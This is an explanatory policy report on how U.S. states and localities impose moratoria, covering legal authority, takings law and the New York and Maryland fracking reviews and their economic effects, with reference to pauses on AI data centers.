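# State and local moratoria on fracking, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and what they imply for pauses on AI data centers

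## What is a moratorium, and who may impose one?

A moratorium is a legal halt to new permits or new uses that a government presents as temporary. Unlike a moratorium, a ban has, at least on paper, no end date and no stated condition for lifting it. Since the 1970s, states, provinces, regions, counties and towns have imposed moratoria on genetically modified crops, hydraulic fracturing for gas and new nuclear power plants. In 2025 and 2026, American states and localities began imposing them on the large data centers that train and run AI systems.

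In practice, "moratorium" covers four arrangements. Some pauses end on a set date. In July 2026, New York's governor stopped certain environmental permits for one year for data centers expected to draw more than 50 megawatts, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Other pauses last until a government finishes a study or plan, like the halt to building that Lake Tahoe's planning agency imposed in 1981 while it wrote new rules for the lake's basin. Some last until an outside event occurs, like state laws that forbid new reactors until a permanent federal repository for nuclear waste exists. Others are outright bans, such as the prohibitions on new reactors that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* counts among state "moratoria".

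The label is a poor guide to how long a halt lasts. The Lake Tahoe dispute led to the main American decision on moratoria, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Chief Justice William Rehnquist pointed out in dissent that landowners there had been unable to build for almost six years, whereas a "permanent" ban on coastal building in an earlier case had lasted less than two. (The six years took in a later court injunction, which the majority left out.)

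The date, finding or event that lifts the halt matters more. The 1981 Tahoe ordinance had no fixed end date, so the trial judge refused to treat it as truly temporary. In *Moratorium Nation*, Bommarito (2026) examined 348 texts of recent American moratoria on data centers, renewable energy and battery storage. About 28 percent ran for a set period and 12 percent expired on a calendar date. Another 13.5 percent ended on a date or on the adoption of new rules, whichever came first, and 7.8 percent had no stated end.

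### The three technologies

In high-volume hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a drilling company injects large amounts of water, sand and chemicals under pressure to crack rock and release the gas or oil inside. People living nearby feared polluted wells, leaking methane, wastewater spills, heavy truck traffic and, where companies pumped the waste back underground, earthquakes. American states normally decide whether a company may drill. Congress exempted most fracking from the federal rules on underground injection in 2005, which left more of the regulation to the states.

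Nuclear plants make electricity from the heat released by splitting uranium atoms. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, states adopted many of their restrictions in the 1970s because there was no federal repository for nuclear waste and because of worries about safety and cost overruns, which grew after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The federal government has the larger role here. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each plant and regulates radiation safety, while states decide whether they need the power and what utilities may charge for it.

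A genetically modified (GM) crop is one whose genes have been altered by genetic engineering, such as canola that survives a herbicide sprayed on the weeds around it. Opponents worried about food safety and herbicide use. Many farmers feared that pollen or stray seed might mix GM material into a neighbor's harvest, and that the neighbor would then lose buyers who wanted none. National regulators, or the European Union for its members, normally decide whether a crop is safe to grow. States and regions have mostly intervened over coexistence, which means growing and handling GM and non-GM crops in the same region while keeping them apart.

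### Where the power comes from

American states may halt an activity under their police power, an inherent authority to legislate for public health, safety and welfare. A state legislature can use this power directly, but a county or town has only the share that the state has passed down, usually through a zoning statute. Bommarito traces most of those statutes to a model act that the federal Commerce Department first printed in 1924. Since *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* (1926), in which the Supreme Court approved zoning, courts have deferred to local lawmakers wherever the merits of a zoning measure are "fairly debatable". Challengers therefore do better by arguing that the locality lacked the power to adopt the measure.

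States give localities that power in two main ways. Under Dillon's Rule, named after a nineteenth-century Iowa judge, a locality has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those necessarily implied by the grant, and those essential to the locality's purposes. Courts resolve any doubt against the locality. Under home rule, the locality has a general power to make laws, and a court asks whether the state has forbidden the measure. Bommarito counts roughly 31 states that apply some form of Dillon's Rule, but many of them mix the two, with home rule for cities and Dillon's Rule for counties or townships.

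Virginia shows Dillon's Rule at its strictest. In January 1974 the supervisors of Fairfax County, outside Washington, declared that rapid growth had created an emergency. They stopped accepting site plans and preliminary subdivision plats (maps that divide land into lots) until the end of June 1975, when they expected to have a new zoning map. Landowners sued, and the county lost in the Supreme Court of Virginia in *Bd. of Sup'rs of Fairfax Cty. v. Horne* (1975). The court noted that the legislature had recently rejected a proposal to reverse Dillon's Rule for cities and some counties. It also found that the planning statutes set out local powers in great detail and let applicants go to court after sixty days without a decision, but gave counties no power to suspend filings. In response to the county's reasons for needing a pause, the court said that balancing growth against property rights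 was the legislature's job.

The ruling is slightly narrower than it is often taken to be, because the court assumed, without deciding, that Fairfax's additional freeze on rezoning applications was valid. Bommarito nonetheless reads *Horne*, together with a 1977 case, as leaving Virginia localities with no power to impose moratoria. Loudoun County, the largest data center market in the world, likewise concluded that it could not impose a blanket pause, and spent more than a year rewriting its zoning so that each data center needs special approval.

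The law is less clear in Michigan. Its constitution gives cities and villages home rule, but townships have only the police power the state grants them, as the Michigan Court of Appeals (1970) explained. No statute gives cities, villages or townships a general power to impose moratoria. Bommarito finds the townships' authority in the interim zoning section of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006). But that section applies only while a community prepares an "initial zoning ordinance", for one year plus up to two years of renewals. It does not seem to cover a township that already has zoning and wants a pause while it writes rules for data centers.

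Such a township has to rely on case law. Michigan State University Extension's *A zoning moratorium should only be done with caution* lists rulings in which appeals courts allowed brief halts to building permits or sewer connections. Michigan State University Extension's companion piece, *Caution*, infers some authority from a general clause on land use and cites a federal appeals court that accepted a pause of 182 days. According to Bommarito, no Michigan appellate court has upheld a moratorium longer than six months. Dozens of Michigan communities have paused data centers anyway, some for a year, and developers have begun to sue. CBS News reported in *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium* that one sued the city of Gibraltar in August 2026.

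Garfield Township tried to prepare for such a suit. Its trustees adopted a written procedure for moratoria before they adopted a one-year pause. The township supervisor told Milligan (2026), in *Garfield Township Issues Moratorium on Data Centers*, that places with "knee-jerk" moratoria were losing in court. Michigan law also makes a pause easier to defend than a ban. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026) cites a rule against zoning that totally excludes a land use with a demonstrated need in the locality or the surrounding area. No court has decided whether a data center developer could demonstrate that need.

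So a Virginia county cannot impose a moratorium until the legislature grants it the power, while a Michigan township with a plausible claim to that power can impose one and keep it in place unless a court rules against it. A moratorium with a weak legal basis can end quickly. Texas counties generally have no zoning authority, and when Hill County paused data centers in 2026, a developer sued for $100 million. WilmerHale reports that the commissioners rescinded the pause two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees.

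The form of a moratorium also affects the procedure a locality must follow. An interim zoning ordinance temporarily removes a use from those permitted in a district, or freezes the zoning map. Because it is zoning, the locality must give notice, hold a hearing and usually send the proposal through its planning commission. A police-power ordinance regulates an activity as a danger to the public, and a council can pass one with fewer procedural steps. However, Bommarito explains that a judge may decide the ordinance was really regulating land use and void it because the council skipped the zoning steps. Councils in a hurry also pass moratoria by resolution. Some courts reject these on the principle that only an ordinance can suspend an ordinance, although Michigan State University Extension notes that Michigan appeals courts have let some short moratoria by resolution stand.

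Even a locality with clear authority can lose it through preemption, the rule that a higher government's law overrides a lower government's law on the same matter. A legislature may preempt lower laws explicitly in a statute, or a court may infer preemption because the two laws conflict or because the higher government has taken over the whole subject. Federal law can preempt a state's measure (nuclear safety is the standard example), and state law can preempt a town's, even if the town has home rule.

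### When a pause becomes a taking

Even a government that clearly has the power to impose a moratorium may have to compensate property owners. The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation, and since 1922 the Supreme Court has accepted that a regulation can go far enough to be a taking. In 1987 the Court held that the government owes compensation even for a temporary taking, but it did not decide when a temporary restriction counts as a taking.

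For most regulations, courts decide whether the government must compensate the owner by applying the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They weigh the regulation's economic effect on the owner, how far it upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. No single factor decides a case. *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) set a much harsher rule for regulations that permanently remove all economically beneficial use of land. The government must normally pay in those cases, and courts don't weigh the other factors.

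The Tahoe landowners wanted the courts to apply the *Lucas* rule to moratoria. The regional agency had halted building on the most sensitive land for two years from August 1981, then for another eight months because its plan was still not ready. Some 400 of those who sued owned vacant lots, most of them bought for a family home. They argued that the agency had taken every use of their land for 32 months and owed them for that period. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a court must look at the whole of an owner's interest, including how long it lasts. If owners could treat the months of the restriction as a separate piece of property, every delay, even an ordinary wait for a permit, would count as a total loss. He also worried that officials who had to pay for planning time would rush their plans or stop using moratoria,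 and that owners would hurry to build before new rules arrived.

The decision held only that a moratorium is neither automatically a taking nor automatically exempt from being one. People often describe it as approving a 32-month moratorium, which overstates what governments won. The owners had challenged only the enactment of the rules and had given up any claim under *Penn Central*. The majority said in one footnote that such a claim might have succeeded, and in another that it was not calling 32 months mild.

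The opinion's remark about one year has also been overstated. Bommarito reports the Court as cautioning that moratoria longer than a year "should" meet special skepticism, and much practical advice treats a year as the point at which a moratorium becomes legally risky. Stevens wrote only that this "may well be true". He immediately added that the Court could not treat every delay of over a year as unconstitutional, given the trial court's finding that the agency's 32 months were not unreasonable. He left the task of setting a general time limit to state legislatures, several of which had already set one for interim zoning, from six months in Colorado to three years in Michigan. A year is therefore a sensible figure for planning, though the Court did not make it a constitutional limit.

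For the technologies in this report, the *Penn Central* factors usually favor the government. A farmer who cannot lease a field for a data center can still farm it, though someone who owns only the gas beneath a field has fewer other uses for that property. An owner who has already spent money has a stronger case, and may also have a separate claim to vested rights, meaning a right to finish a project already permitted or substantially begun when the rules changed. A developer is suing Chatham County, North Carolina, on that theory. According to WilmerHale, the developer says it spent over $11 million on a 750-megawatt data center in reliance on a county zoning permit.

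### The duty to study

Courts are lenient toward moratoria largely because a pause is meant to give governments time to plan, and they have come to require that planning. The usual starting point is the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Almquist v. Town of Marshan* (1976). Earle Almquist, a farmer, had spent about six months negotiating with a rural town board over a proposal to divide 82.5 acres into 26 house lots. On the night the proposal came up for approval, the board halted all development for six months, later extended to seven, so that county planners could help it write a comprehensive plan. The zoning that followed required at least ten acres for a house on farmable land, four times what Almquist had proposed.

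The court found that the town could do this under its general police powers, even though no statute specifically authorized it. Virginia's judges had refused to reason this way a year earlier. But the court said a moratorium must be imposed in good faith, must not discriminate and must be limited in duration. The town must also proceed promptly with its study and then adopt its new zoning without delay. The court distinguished an earlier case in which Minneapolis had held up building permits for nine years while it considered a zoning plan. Almquist had out-of-pocket costs of about $3,000, and the court sent his claim back for trial to determine whether the moratorium had harmed him so unfairly that the town should exempt or pay him.

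Minnesota later put moratoria into statute, and the order in which a city acts matters there. The state's Supreme Court upheld one city's pause on pawnshops after finding that the city had authorized its zoning study before adopting the pause.

California and North Carolina spell out the duty in more detail, as Bommarito describes. To impose a moratorium, a California city or county needs a four-fifths vote and a finding of a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. The first pause lasts 45 days, and extensions can bring the total to two years. Ten days before a pause expires, officials must issue a written report on what they have done. The threat requirement may prove to be a real constraint. A developer is using it to challenge Imperial County's data center moratorium, and at a hearing in July 2026 the judge pressed the county to identify the harm that justified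 the moratorium.

North Carolina requires more of localities when they adopt a moratorium. The ordinance must state the problem, the alternatives the locality considered, the approvals it is suspending, the end date and the reasons for it, and the work officials will do during the pause. The locality cannot extend the pause unless it has taken "all reasonable and feasible steps" to deal with the problem.

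None of this binds a council until someone sues, and a lawsuit takes time. Michigan State University Extension repeats an old joke that a moratorium should always be shorter than the wait for a court date. Many councils don't build a record to support their moratorium. Nearly two thirds of the texts in Bommarito's sample state an intention to study the problem, but about a quarter contain no findings.

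## What did the fracking reviews in New York and Maryland find?

New York and Maryland both lie partly over the Marcellus Shale, a gas-bearing rock formation that also runs under Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia. New York and Maryland held off on high-volume fracking and had their agencies study it while companies drilled in Pennsylvania. The agencies reported within a month of each other in late 2014. New York's health department advised against fracking because nobody knew enough about the risks, while Maryland's environmental agencies recommended allowing it under strict rules. Both states eventually banned it.

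### New York's drafts, 2008 to 2012

New York's pause grew out of its environmental review law. The state had long permitted ordinary gas wells, including some that used small-scale fracturing, under a 1992 "generic" impact statement. A generic statement covers a whole class of activity, so the state doesn't have to write a full review for every well. The 1992 statement did not cover high-volume fracking, which uses far more water and often puts several wells on one large pad. In July 2008 the state began work on a supplement. Governor David Paterson halted high-volume fracking until the Department of Environmental Conservation finished it, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *New York state decides to ban hydraulic fracturing* (2015). Officials expected to finish quickly but took seven years.

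The department published a first draft in September 2009. Many commenters objected that it had not fully studied how gas might migrate underground or what would happen to the waste, and had neglected noise, traffic and the character of small towns. According to the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *Final Supplemental Generic Environmental Impact Statement* (2015), Paterson ordered a second draft in 2010 and barred permits until the whole review was final. The pause therefore had no fixed end date.

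The second draft, of September 2011, was a plan for allowing fracking. Under the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *2011 Recommendations for Permitting High-Volume Hydraulic Fracturing* (2011), drillers would have had to stay at least 2,000 feet from public water supplies and 500 feet from private wells, unless the landowner agreed to less. They could not have drilled on the state's 18 primary aquifers, or in and around the watersheds that supply New York City and Syracuse with unfiltered water. Most wells would have needed an extra layer of cemented casing to prevent gas leaks, and drillers would have had to store wastewater in watertight tanks instead of open pits. More than 80 percent of the Marcellus area where gas extraction was viable would have been open to drilling. The department estimated from industry projections that it might receive 1,700 to 2,500 well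 applications in a peak year.

Officials seemed to think these precautions were enough. In February 2012, an internal document on health effects stated that "significant adverse impacts on human health are not expected" from routine operations if drillers followed the state's requirements. That May, the environmental commissioner, Joseph Martens, said the draft had concluded that "we could do this safely in New York". WRVO's *Report from state health department says fracking could be done safely* (2013) adds that the internal document advised against calculating the risks at specific sites, because staff would have had to make too many assumptions. Its conclusion was therefore a judgment that the precautions would work, without an estimate of the harm if they failed.

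On September 20, 2012, Martens cited growing concern about public health and asked the state health commissioner, Nirav Shah, to check whether the proposed precautions were adequate. Reporters obtained the February document in January 2013. The New York Times' *Gas Drilling Is Called Safe in New York* (2013) still described limited drilling along the Pennsylvania border as the most likely outcome.

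### How the health review worked

Shah's staff began by asking three outside experts whether the environmental department had missed any health effects, whether drillers needed to take further precautions, and whether the state's monitoring plans were good enough. The questions and the answers all left room for drilling to go ahead. One of the experts was Adgate, an environmental health researcher at the University of Colorado (Adgate 2013). Another, Richard Jackson, had run the federal government's National Center for Environmental Health. Neither Jackson's letter nor the third expert's recommended a ban. Jackson wrote that the state had shown "due diligence". He did not endorse fracking, but if the state approved it, he wanted a slow, phased start, with health officials tracking the effects. The third expert also favored phasing drilling in and called many of the proposed precautions a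 model for other states.

The department then widened the review. Howard Zucker, who succeeded Shah, explained the change in a letter at the front of the New York State Department of Health's *A Public Health Review of High Volume Hydraulic Fracturing* (2014). Staff would now assess the science as a whole, asking whether anyone had enough information to determine the likely effects on health in New York and whether the precautions used in other states were working. The outside experts had answered Martens's original question with a list of extra safeguards, and the department could have done the same. The wider review also allowed it to answer "no" even if nobody had shown that fracking made people ill.

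More than 20 scientists and health specialists spent about 4,500 hours on the review, roughly what one full-time employee would work in the 27 months from Martens's request to the final report. They read studies of pollution and of illness near wells, but didn't try to cover all the literature. They also read health assessments from elsewhere, including Maryland's, and talked to officials in other states.

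The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *New York State Department of Health Completes Review of High-volume Hydraulic Fracturing* (2014), a press release, reports field visits and discussions in nearly all the states with high-volume fracking. The review itself describes meetings with the state governments of California, Texas and Illinois in the summer of 2013. Of the three states, only Texas had long experience with commercial-scale shale fracking. Most fracking in California was low-volume, which New York already allowed, and Illinois was still writing its rules.

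### What the health department found

The evidence on air pollution was mixed. In Texas, researchers had analyzed 4.6 million readings taken over more than ten years around Fort Worth, where companies were fracking the Barnett Shale. They concluded that gas production had not exposed communities to harmful levels of the chemicals they measured. Researchers in Colorado, however, had found relatively high exposures among people living within half a mile of wells. The New York State Department of Health noted that the Colorado team had used samples from close to the wells, which might explain the difference. In West Virginia, researchers had found occasional spikes of dust and benzene, probably from trucks, at least 625 feet from the center of a well pad, the distance the state required between a pad's center and the nearest home.

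The department had better evidence of a specific problem with water. Researchers had traced clusters of methane in groundwater to gas wells with failed cement or faulty casing. Others had documented spills, poorly treated wastewater and a build-up of radium at some disposal sites. Most of these studies did not measure whether anyone had drunk contaminated water. The failures they described were mostly in construction and waste handling, so stricter rules might have prevented many of them, but only if drillers complied. The department said it still had doubts about how well the common precautions worked, "at least as these have been implemented in other states". New York's proposed rules were stricter than many of those, so results from other states could not show how well New York's rules would have worked.

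Fracking had also caused earthquakes. Residents in Oklahoma had felt some of them, and a series in British Columbia had reached magnitude 3.8. Ohio had responded by requiring drillers to install seismic monitors at wells near known faults and to stop work after even a very small tremor. The health department described the earthquakes as relatively mild and said their effect on public health was unknown. It had firmer evidence on road accidents. In Pennsylvania counties with heavy drilling, accident rates were 15 to 65 percent higher than in counties without it. This difference is plausible because a single horizontal well can need 1,500 to 2,000 truck trips over its life.

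The department was most cautious about illness. It relied on two studies of newborns. Hill, a researcher at Cornell University, found that Pennsylvania babies whose mothers lived within 2.5 kilometers of a gas well had lower birth weights than babies whose mothers lived equally close to a site where a company later drilled one. Hill found no difference in birth defects. McKenzie and colleagues studied 124,842 births in rural Colorado. Among babies whose mothers lived near the most wells, congenital heart defects were 30 percent more common than among babies whose mothers had no wells within ten miles, but low birth weight was less common. The department concluded that any link between living near wells and birth outcomes was "unclear". Both teams used distance from a well as a stand-in for exposure to pollution, so neither could say what might have caused the differences.

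In surveys, people living near wells reported rashes, nosebleeds, headaches and breathing trouble. The department treated these reports only as ideas for further research, because most participants were self-selected and the symptoms are common everywhere. It gave only slightly more weight to a study that found no rise in childhood cancer in Pennsylvania, because too little time had passed for most cancers to appear.

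The department therefore based its advice on "significant uncertainties" about which illnesses fracking might cause, how likely they were and how well the precautions worked. It noted that strong evidence on environmental disease usually takes many studies over many years, and that the most useful projects were unfinished. Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, planned to study 30,000 asthma patients and 22,000 pregnancies near gas wells. The federal Environmental Protection Agency did not expect to complete its study of drinking water before 2016.

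The department did not clearly say what evidence would justify reopening the question. In the review, it asked for enough information to be confident that the overall risk was low, not a guarantee of absolute safety. The press release stated the position more strictly, saying that fracking should not go ahead "absent conclusive studies that disprove health concerns", a standard very few industries could meet. At the cabinet meeting on December 17, 2014, Zucker instead offered a personal test, saying he would not let his family live in a community with fracking.

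Because New York had no high-volume wells to measure, nearly all the evidence came from places that were already drilling, mainly Pennsylvania, Texas, Colorado, West Virginia, Ohio and Oklahoma. The health department did some original desk work, such as a calculation suggesting that Marcellus gas would add only a small fraction to the radon in people's homes. The environmental department also drew heavily on Pennsylvania's data about spills, enforcement and water use, and Martens visited a well pad in LeRoy, Pennsylvania, where contaminants had run into a stream. So the pause mainly gave New York time to learn from drilling elsewhere, and the state made its decision before the results of the largest studies of its neighbors were out.

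### From advice to statute

Martens announced at the same meeting that he would prohibit high-volume fracking. Besides Zucker's reasons, he cited the growing number of towns that had banned drilling and the state's planned exclusions, which covered much of the remaining land. He believed the risks substantially outweighed any likely economic benefit.

The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation then finished its impact statement, which was more cautious about fracking than its earlier drafts. Staff removed what they called "conclusory language" about how well the proposed precautions would work. They deleted a 2011 passage on the possible public need for fracking and its benefits, saying their responses to comments covered the subject more accurately. They also wrote that uncertainty about the risks had been growing. By then the department had received more than 260,000 comments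 on its drafts and proposed rules. On June 29, 2015, Martens issued the findings statement that made the ban official and called it "the only reasonable alternative", as Carrier Management (2015) reported.

Zucker had advised the state to wait "until the science provides sufficient information", and Martens had said he would prohibit fracking "at this time". Their wording allowed the state to change its mind later. *Hydrofracking Ban Codified in New York* reports that the legislature put the prohibition into law in April 2020 as part of a budget bill. The statute, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Well permits*, forbids permits for any well that uses at least 300,000 gallons of water for fracturing. The legislature chose not to set a condition for lifting this ban, although the same subdivision contains a moratorium on fracturing with gelled propane that lasts until the environmental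 department publishes an analysis of the effects.

### Was New York's decision political?

Supporters of drilling thought the health review was a cover for a political choice. Barclay Damon's *NY's Ban on Hydraulic Fracturing* (2014), a law firm's post siding with the drillers, argues this in most detail. The environmental department had twice published drafts that set out how to permit fracking. Its commissioner had said fracking could be safe, and the leaked health document had reached the same conclusion. The health department then worked in secret for 22 months on a review that officials had expected to take a few weeks, and reached the opposite conclusion under a new commissioner. Governor Andrew Cuomo, who had won reelection the month before, introduced the decision by calling fracking the most emotionally charged issue his administration had faced.

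The firm also attacked Martens's economic argument. Martens had said that local bans and the state's own exclusions would leave only 37 percent of New York's Marcellus area open to drilling. Barclay Damon replied that this was still a vast area, that each well would still bring royalties and taxes, and that fewer wells would also mean lower risks. It added that towns that did not want drilling could already refuse it, so their objections were no reason to stop towns that did.

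The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby, agreed. The institute's *Study Provides New Impetus for New York Fracking* (Green, 2013) had already summarized the leaked document as showing that fracking could be done safely in New York. After the ban, the institute's New York director, Karen Moreau, told Oil & Gas Journal that the state's families had lost out to "political gamesmanship". *New York State Formally Adopts Ban on Fracking*, written by lawyers for National Law Review, argues that the findings statement rested on vague claims about health risks that the state had never quantified.

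The state responded that the evidence had changed. A spokeswoman for the environmental department told WRVO that the leaked document was a partial, outdated summary and "not a health assessment". Cuomo said that the commissioners had made the decision and had based it on the facts.

The dates support part of this answer. Many of the studies that the health department discussed at length appeared in 2013 or 2014, after someone in the administration wrote the leaked document. They include the Colorado study of births and the research that traced methane to faulty wells. But the reassuring Texas air study also appeared in 2014, and the department found serious flaws in several of the more alarming papers. The new research can explain why officials became less sure that fracking was safe, but not why they chose a ban over the cautious, phased start that two of their own advisers had discussed.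 That choice depended on a judgment, which no study could settle, about how much uncertainty New Yorkers should have to live with.

The leaked document did not have better science behind it either, since its conclusion depended on precautions that nobody had yet tried in New York. Scientific American's *Fracking Banned in New York* suggested that companies can frack safely but often don't, which probably comes closest to reconciling the two documents. In 2012 officials considered what would happen if drillers followed the rules, and in 2014 they paid more attention to what had happened in other states.

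The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, and opponents of fracking shared it. In September 2012, Katherine Nadeau of the group Environmental Advocates filed a public-records request for the state's existing reports on health effects. The administration told her it was still searching and could not respond until the end of January. Because officials did not release the drafts, outsiders could not see when or why the health department's thinking changed.

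### Maryland's review

Only a small part of western Maryland lies over the Marcellus Shale. In 2011 Governor Martin O'Malley, a Democrat, set up the Marcellus Shale Safe Drilling Initiative by executive order. He directed the state's environment and natural resources departments to find out "whether and how" companies could produce gas "without unacceptable risks" to health, safety and the environment. An advisory commission included local officials, residents, environmentalists and people from the industry.

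The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Draft for Public Comment Executive Summary* lists the study's three parts. The departments finished the first, on how to tax drillers and hold them liable for damage, in December 2011. They were planning for the consequences of drilling before they had decided whether to allow it. The second part was a set of best practices for every stage of gas production, which the departments sent to the governor and legislature in July 2014 as the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Marcellus Shale Safe Drilling Initiative Study* (2014). The third covered the likely effects of drilling in Maryland.

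For the third part, Maryland commissioned a health study from the University of Maryland's School of Public Health and an economic study from Towson University, and the two departments wrote a risk assessment themselves. The health researchers rated eight hazards, and New York's health department summarized the results in its own review. The researchers found a high likelihood of harm to public health from four: air pollution, dangers to workers, strain on local health care, and social changes like those a boom brings to a small town. They rated the likelihood as moderately high for noise, wastewater and the combined effect of several exposures, and low for earthquakes. They also made 52 recommendations for reducing the risks, according to a state notice reposted by the local blog SBYNews as *Comments on the Report Will be Accepted Through October 3* (2014). Many of these matched the best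 practices that the departments had just published.

The departments released their draft final report on November 25, 2014, three weeks before Zucker gave his advice in New York. According to the State of Maryland's *MD report recommends permitting Marcellus Shale development under health environmental safety rules* (2014), they recommended allowing companies to drill under strict rules. They thought drillers who followed those rules could reduce the risks to an acceptable level. WITF, a public broadcaster in Pennsylvania, reported in *Maryland governor proposes stringent fracking regulations* (2014) that the proposed rules were among the toughest in the country. It added that O'Malley would leave office in January and that nobody knew what his successor would do with the rules.

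Tidwell, an opponent of fracking, said in *Statement from Mike Tidwell, Director of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network* that the report had not proved that fracking could be acceptably safe in Maryland. But he praised many of Maryland's rules as groundbreaking and thought that neighboring states where companies were already drilling, such as Pennsylvania, should consider adopting them.

In 2015 Maryland's legislature barred fracking permits until October 2017 and told the environment department to write rules in the meantime. The new governor, Larry Hogan, a Republican, let the bill become law without signing it. In the spring of 2017, months before the moratorium would have expired, the legislature replaced it with a permanent ban. Hogan signed the ban, so Maryland never tested whether its strict rules would have worked.

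### How far did the studies decide the outcome?

Maryland's agencies recommended drilling and New York's recommended against it, even though the two states had much the same evidence and Maryland's researchers were more alarmed by it. They rated half of the hazards they studied as highly likely to harm public health, while New York's health department said only that it could not determine the risk. New York's staff had read Maryland's health study and cited it as further proof that large gaps in knowledge remained.

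Much of the difference probably came from the questions officials asked. O'Malley told the departments to work out how drilling might be done acceptably, so they treated each hazard as something to regulate. Zucker's staff asked whether anyone knew enough to judge the risk, and saw gaps in the research as reasons to wait. Both approaches are defensible, but the choice between them strongly influences what a review concludes.

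Maryland gives clearer evidence than New York that the studies did not decide the matter, because Maryland's lawmakers and governor went against their own agencies' recommendation. In New York, Cuomo had promised to follow his experts' advice, and he did. He might have allowed drilling if Zucker's review had come out the other way, or his administration might have already made up its mind. The public record is consistent with both possibilities.

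A ban also cost the industry fairly little in both states. Maryland had little shale. New York had much more, but the president of the Marcellus Shale Coalition, an industry group, told Oil & Gas Journal that drilling there was not imminent, because companies still had plenty of promising sites in Pennsylvania and knew the rules there. Landowners in southern New York who had hoped for royalties stood to lose more than the drillers.

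The reviews did influence New York's decision indirectly. Each round of study led the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation to consider wider buffers and more areas closed to drilling. It acknowledged that these restrictions would raise the industry's costs and reduce the economic benefits. Between 2011 and 2014, the share of the Marcellus that officials expected to be open to drilling fell from over 80 percent to 37 percent, partly because of town bans that had spread during the delay. The expected benefits of fracking were therefore much smaller by the time Martens weighed them against the risks.

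The studies that Zucker said New York should wait for have no formal role in deciding whether the ban stays. Since 2020, lifting it has required the legislature to vote to change the law, even if Geisinger or the Environmental Protection Agency were to report reassuring results.

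## What did New York gain and lose by keeping fracking out?

When New York's officials decided to keep fracking out, they had little evidence from places like their own. Researchers have since produced much more by comparing the state's southern counties with the Pennsylvania counties across the border, where companies did drill. Their results suggest that New York landowners missed out on substantial income and that New Yorkers near the border avoided some serious illness, though the size of both effects is uncertain.

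### The border as a natural experiment

Southern New York and northern Pennsylvania provide a natural experiment, a comparison of places that differ because of a law or an accident rather than a researcher's assignment. The two areas have similar farms, small towns and rock. Gas companies were signing leases in both states, and in May 2008 a group of landowners in Broome County, New York, agreed to lease more than 50,000 acres to XTO Energy. Two months later, New York's governor halted high-volume fracking. By late 2014, companies had drilled 7,797 shale wells in Pennsylvania and none in New York.

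Because the two sides of the border already differed somewhat before 2008, researchers measure how much each side changed and subtract one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. If heart attack admissions fell by five per 1,000 people in New York and by two in Pennsylvania, they would attribute the difference of three to drilling.

This comparison is fair only if the two sides would have changed by the same amount without drilling. The moratorium must not have altered conditions in Pennsylvania, for instance by sending more drillers there, and the effects of Pennsylvania's wells must have mostly stayed in Pennsylvania. New York also must not have acted because of something already happening in its border counties. That last condition seems to hold. *Valuation of Expectations* (Boslett, Guilfoos and Lang, 2015) points out that much of the support for the moratorium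 came from other parts of the state, and that 14 of the 37 New York towns studied passed resolutions in favor of drilling. The timing is more of a problem, because the moratorium began less than two months before the financial crisis of September 2008, which could have affected the two states differently.

### What landowners and workers missed

Boslett and his coauthors used house prices to estimate what drilling was worth to people living above the shale. In 2007, buyers would pay more for a house if they expected a gas lease and less if they expected polluted water. The moratorium removed both prospects, so the change in price should show which mattered more.

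The study used sales from 2006 to 2011 of homes with private water wells in three New York counties and two in Pennsylvania. These homes are mostly rural, and their owners had the most to gain from leases and the most to fear from contamination. The preferred sample had 1,018 sales, all within five miles of the border and above shale 100 to 200 feet thick. Prices on the two sides had moved together before the moratorium. Afterward, New York homes lost 23 percent of their value relative to Pennsylvania homes, or $25,531 on average. (The model uses the logarithm of price, so the exact figure is closer to 21 percent.) The study estimates that this loss equals $1,649 a year per house when spread over the 30-year life of a well at 5 percent interest.

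That is a plausible amount given what companies were paying. Signing bonuses averaged about $2,700 an acre, and Pennsylvania law guarantees landowners a royalty of at least 12.5 percent of the value of the gas. Landowners in Bradford County, Pennsylvania, had received around $160 million in royalties by late 2012. But royalties depend on the price of gas, which fell sharply after the summer of 2008 and stayed low for most of the next decade, so later wells would have paid less than people expected from the early leases.

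The 23 percent measures what buyers expected, and they may have been wrong. Boslett and colleagues treat it as the net value of drilling only if buyers were certain of drilling before July 2008, ruled it out afterward, and judged its benefits and harms correctly. If buyers had instead lowered their estimate of the chance of drilling from 90 percent to 40 percent, the true value would be twice as high. If they had underestimated the harm to health, the true value would be lower. They probably did underestimate it, since almost none of the health research existed in 2008.

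Other economists had found that homes on well water lost up to 22 percent of their value when companies drilled nearby. Most of their evidence came from western Pennsylvania, where earlier owners had often sold the gas rights separately, so many homeowners lived with the trucks and noise but received no royalties. In the border counties, most owners still held their gas rights. Drilling was therefore a good prospect mainly for people who owned the gas, and a tenant would have gained little from a gas lease.

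Jobs are a weaker argument for drilling. *The Economic Impact of Shale Gas Development* (Cosgrove, LaFave and colleagues, 2015) compared the three most heavily drilled Pennsylvania border counties with nine New York counties from 2001 to 2013. Each Pennsylvania county gained about 308 jobs in natural resources and mining and 136 in construction, but the paper found no statistically significant change in total employment or total wages. Its estimate for total employment was a gain of 833 jobs per county, with a margin of error that ran from a loss of 1,600 to a gain of more than 3,000. In counties averaging fewer than 50,000 residents, there could have been a real boom that the data were too noisy to detect.

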